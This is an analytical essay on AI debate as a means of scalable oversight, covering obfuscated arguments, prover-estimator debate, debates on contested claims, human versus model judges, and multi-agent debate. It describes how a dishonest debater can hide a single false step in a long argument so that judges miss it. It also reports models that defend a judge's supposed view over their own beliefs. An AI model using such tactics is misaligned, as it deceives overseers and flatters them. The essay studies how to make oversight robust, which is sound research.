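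To build an obfuscated argument, the dishonest debater picks a supporting claim that would probably be true if its answer were right and has about a 50 per cent chance of being true if the answer is wrong. It then defends that claim in the same way, and so on. If the finished argument has 1,000 steps and one is false, a judge who checks ten at random has a 1 per cent chance of finding the error. Otherwise, every step the judge checks will be correct, as in an honest argument.

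Barnes and Christiano had found remedies for other tricks. For example, when a debater exploited an ambiguous word, the opponent could question a saved copy of that debater about what it had meant. They had no remedy for obfuscation, and concluded that if debaters have limited computing power, people can trust only arguments that are short enough to search for errors or robust enough to hold up despite a few.

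These debates produced examples of failure instead of an average score, and later experiments were poorly suited to finding more failures. Three rounds of 150 words about a story leave little room for an argument with hundreds of steps. In a 2025 comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), Irving complained more broadly that experiments since the original paper had been "too underpowered in various ways to detect the problem", and that researchers had therefore done too little work on the details.

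Beth Barnes replied that she preferred well-trained human judges and a demanding standard, such as getting the right answer with very high reliability. If researchers instead aim to beat a baseline by a statistically significant margin, she wrote, they need many examples, and each one has to be "cheap / shallow". This is the most direct support for the narrowing view from within the field. But Barnes was describing the effect of a standard, and neither she nor Irving blamed conferences or reviewers for it. The physics questions also had known answers. The usual experiment left out long arguments and practised judges here.

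### Prover-estimator debate

Doubly-efficient debate avoids obfuscation by making the debater write everything out. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, wanted to keep debates short, so they gave the two sides different jobs:

1. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller claims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true.
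3. Alice picks one and says whether Bob's figure is too high, too low or right.
4. They repeat the process with that claim. In each round the judge checks whether Bob's new figures fit his earlier one, and in the last round the judge rules on the remaining claim directly.

Alice gains points when she correctly predicts the direction of Bob's error and loses them when she is wrong. Round k is worth rᵏ points, where r is greater than 2. If r is 3, the third round is worth 27 points, more than the first two together (3 + 9 = 12). Suppose Alice is honest and Bob gives her claim a falsely low probability. He must eventually either start giving accurate figures, which will contradict his earlier ones, or face the judge in the last round, where Alice wins enough points to outweigh all the earlier rounds.

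If Alice hides an error that neither of them can find, Bob can now give low probabilities to the claims he is unsure about instead of having to find it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that Bob, using not much more computation than Alice, can choose probabilities that she cannot distinguish from the true ones. Her guesses about his errors are then no better than chance, and her average score is close to zero.

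This protection makes some honest arguments unusable. The protocol requires stable arguments, whose conclusions do not depend on small changes in the probabilities. If a proof needs all of its 100 steps to be correct, and Bob gives each step an independent 99 per cent chance, his estimates give the whole proof only a 37 per cent chance of being right (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37), even if every step is true. An argument that rests on several independent pieces of evidence is more stable. If Alice has no stable argument, the protocol rejects her claim even when it is true, but it should not reward her for lying.

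Barnes admired the formal work but did not think it solved the examples in the original post. She pointed out that the stability condition excludes any argument in which errors can accumulate, including a proof that depends on every step. The main theorem also had an error because of how the first preprint defined stability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed it, and they are co-authors of the July 2026 version.

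Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried the protocol with language models trained by reinforcement learning. The theory assumes that both players respond almost as well as possible, but the models settled on strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed no useful information. They published the study in the proceedings of an AAAI symposium, a smaller meeting than the association's main conference.

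The July 2026 version of Brown-Cohen and colleagues' paper lists no conference on its title page, so it had probably not appeared at one by then. Six years after the forum post, work aimed directly at obfuscation had reached preprints and a symposium, while ICML had published a protocol that avoids the problem but has a major drawback. This work is better described as delayed than shut out, and reviewers may have contributed to the delay, but the mathematics was also hard enough that a first attempt failed, and human debates of this kind take a lot of time.

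### Questions with no agreed answer

The narrowing view should apply most strongly to questions with no correct answer. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, used debate on moral dilemmas and matters of opinion, such as whether artificial general intelligence is a threat to humanity. They argued that earlier experimenters had confused lying with defending a false statement. Someone who believes a false statement is not lying when they defend it, and may argue for it as well as an honest opponent argues for the truth.

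The researchers therefore measured what the debaters believed. They asked four models 300 questions, five times each, then reworded the questions. They dropped any question for which rewording changed a model's answer, which left 145. The models then debated one another, and a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, picked the winners. The researchers acknowledged that "we cannot compute judge accuracy here" and reported win rates and Elo ratings instead.

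All four models had higher ratings when they defended the side they believed in. Carro and colleagues took this as support for the 2018 premise that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But Haiku, the judge, tended to choose the same side of a question whoever defended it. It did so in 84.5 per cent of judgements when both debaters wrote at once. If Haiku shared most of the debaters' opinions, they would have won more often when defending those opinions, even without arguing any better. The researchers thought the judge's beliefs had played a substantial part and suggested measuring them in future studies.

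The results are also harder to interpret because GPT-5, when it compared arguments by the same model for and against that model's own view, rated the insincere ones as clearer and more relevant. When the researchers told models that the judge was likely to disagree with them, the models often chose to defend the judge's supposed view over their own. Training models this way might reward flattery, which is a reason to study such questions even when answers can't be scored for accuracy.

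*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* appeared at a NeurIPS 2025 workshop on conversations with language models. A year later, many of the same researchers had a paper in the main programme, the study by Carro and colleagues based on pairs of true and false statements. This fits the narrowing view, since the study with an answer key reached the main programme. But only the second study had human judges, and it is unclear whether the researchers ever submitted the first to the main conference.

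The 2025 main programme did include debates on controversial subjects. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Salman Rahman and colleagues chose 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against scientific articles. Among other criteria, they required that reliable sources could verify each claim. The researchers therefore had correct answers to compare judgments against, even though the public disagreed about the claims.

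Results differed between judges who accepted the scientific consensus and those who doubted it, a comparison that stories from QuALITY could not have provided. Among judges who accepted the consensus, accuracy rose from 64.2 to 71.1 per cent after debate but fell from 63.4 to 55.9 per cent after consultancy. These judges switched from a correct answer to a wrong one in 22.9 per cent of consultancy sessions, compared with 8.6 per cent of debate sessions. Among judges who doubted the consensus, accuracy rose from 62.0 to 69.0 per cent with debate and from 59.3 to 64.3 per cent with consultancy, and the difference between the methods was not significant.

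*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* seems to have grown between its June 2025 preprint and the conference. In the preprint, people judged only claims about COVID-19, and models judged the climate claims. The abstract on the NeurIPS page reports human results for both subjects. Reviewers often ask for a second dataset and may have done so here, but the researchers could equally have planned the extension from the start.

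NeurIPS thus accepted work on a disputed subject with checked answers, while work on questions without answers went to a workshop. This is better evidence for the narrowing view than the history of theory is, but it comes from only two papers.

### The cost of human judges

Debate is meant to help people judge, but language models cost much less to use as judges. Rahman and colleagues screened 650 candidates to find 68 suitable judges. Their 896 sessions on COVID-19 averaged about 11 minutes each, or about 164 hours in total. Elasky and colleagues, who used model judges, noted that human labels are expensive and often unavailable during training.

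Even so, at least one debate study with human judges reached ICML or NeurIPS in each year from 2024 to 2026.

| Study | Conference | Human judges | Judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | ICML 2024 | 21 | 953 |
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (COVID-19 claims) | NeurIPS 2025 | 68 | 896 |
| Carro and colleagues | NeurIPS 2026 | 507 | 507 |

Earlier studies with human judges had appeared at workshops or as preprints, so either the conferences became more open to this work or researchers became more inclined to submit it. Cost explains the shortage of human studies better than hostile reviewers do. However, all three of these studies had answer keys, and in all three people did better with debate, which they had not done in the workshop studies of 2022.

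The number of judgements per person also fell sharply, from about 45 in Khan and colleagues' study to one in the study by Carro and colleagues. There was a good reason for this, since judges who see only one debate cannot carry over what they learned from an earlier one. But they also get no practice, which may matter for the reliability Barnes wanted. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, whose judges took part over several months, the two best judges were right in all 36 of the human debates they judged. Picking the best judges after seeing the results exaggerates their skill, so this is only weak evidence of what practised judges can do.

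Carro and colleagues tried to make inexperienced judges more accurate by combining their decisions. When groups voted, accuracy rose from 43.1 per cent before the debate to 62.5 per cent after it. Discussion among the judges did not improve their accuracy, which was 63.0 per cent before they talked and 62.2 per cent afterwards. The judges' stated confidence was more useful. Across the debate and discussion groups, judges were right 61.3 per cent of the time overall, but 75.0 per cent when they rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100. Only 27.6 per cent of judgements met that threshold.

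Models used as cheaper substitutes for human judges gave conflicting results. Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o the age, politics and beliefs of their human judges, and it reached 78.5 per cent accuracy with debate, compared with 70.1 per cent for the humans. Carro and colleagues also gave models prior beliefs, but debate significantly improved the models' accuracy in only some cases. Researchers who replace people with models to save money may therefore misjudge how much debate helps people.

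### The success of multi-agent debate

Multi-agent debate had none of these difficulties. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models Through Multiagent Debate*, Du, Li and colleagues (2024) had copies of a model read one another's answers and revise their own over several rounds until they settled on one. ICML accepted the paper in 2024. In the 2023 preprint, they reported that the method outperformed single models on six tasks, including when those models reasoned step by step or reviewed their own work. They used the same instructions for every task.

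Some theoretical work on debate included benchmark results. In *Multi-LLM Debate*, a NeurIPS 2024 poster, Estornell and Liu proved that similar models tend to converge on the majority's opinion, even when it is a misconception they all acquired in training. They also proposed three remedies and showed improvements on four common benchmarks. ICML accepted Brown-Cohen and colleagues' paper on doubly-efficient debate, although they could offer no comparable score.

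The convergence problem matters for oversight too. When Carro and colleagues had panels of three identical model judges discuss a debate, judges in the minority changed their answers 25.1 per cent of the time, compared with 8.2 per cent for those in the majority. When the panel had to agree, the figures were 53.8 and 5.1 per cent. A benchmark score for the panel's final answer would not show whether the judges had been persuaded or had just gone along with the others.

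In March 2026 Paper Digest, a service that ranks research papers, placed Du and colleagues' paper third among the most influential from ICML 2024. This suggests that a method suited to ordinary benchmarks can spread widely, but the rank does not show how far the paper was ahead of those by Khan and colleagues, Burns and colleagues or Brown-Cohen and colleagues. A fair comparison would require citation counts for all four from the same date. Even a large gap would be hard to interpret, because anyone who wants more accurate answers can use multi-agent debate, while far fewer people work on supervising models that know more than their judges. Citations from within oversight research would be more informative, since Khan and colleagues' experiment and doubly-efficient debate appeared at the same conference and address the same problem.
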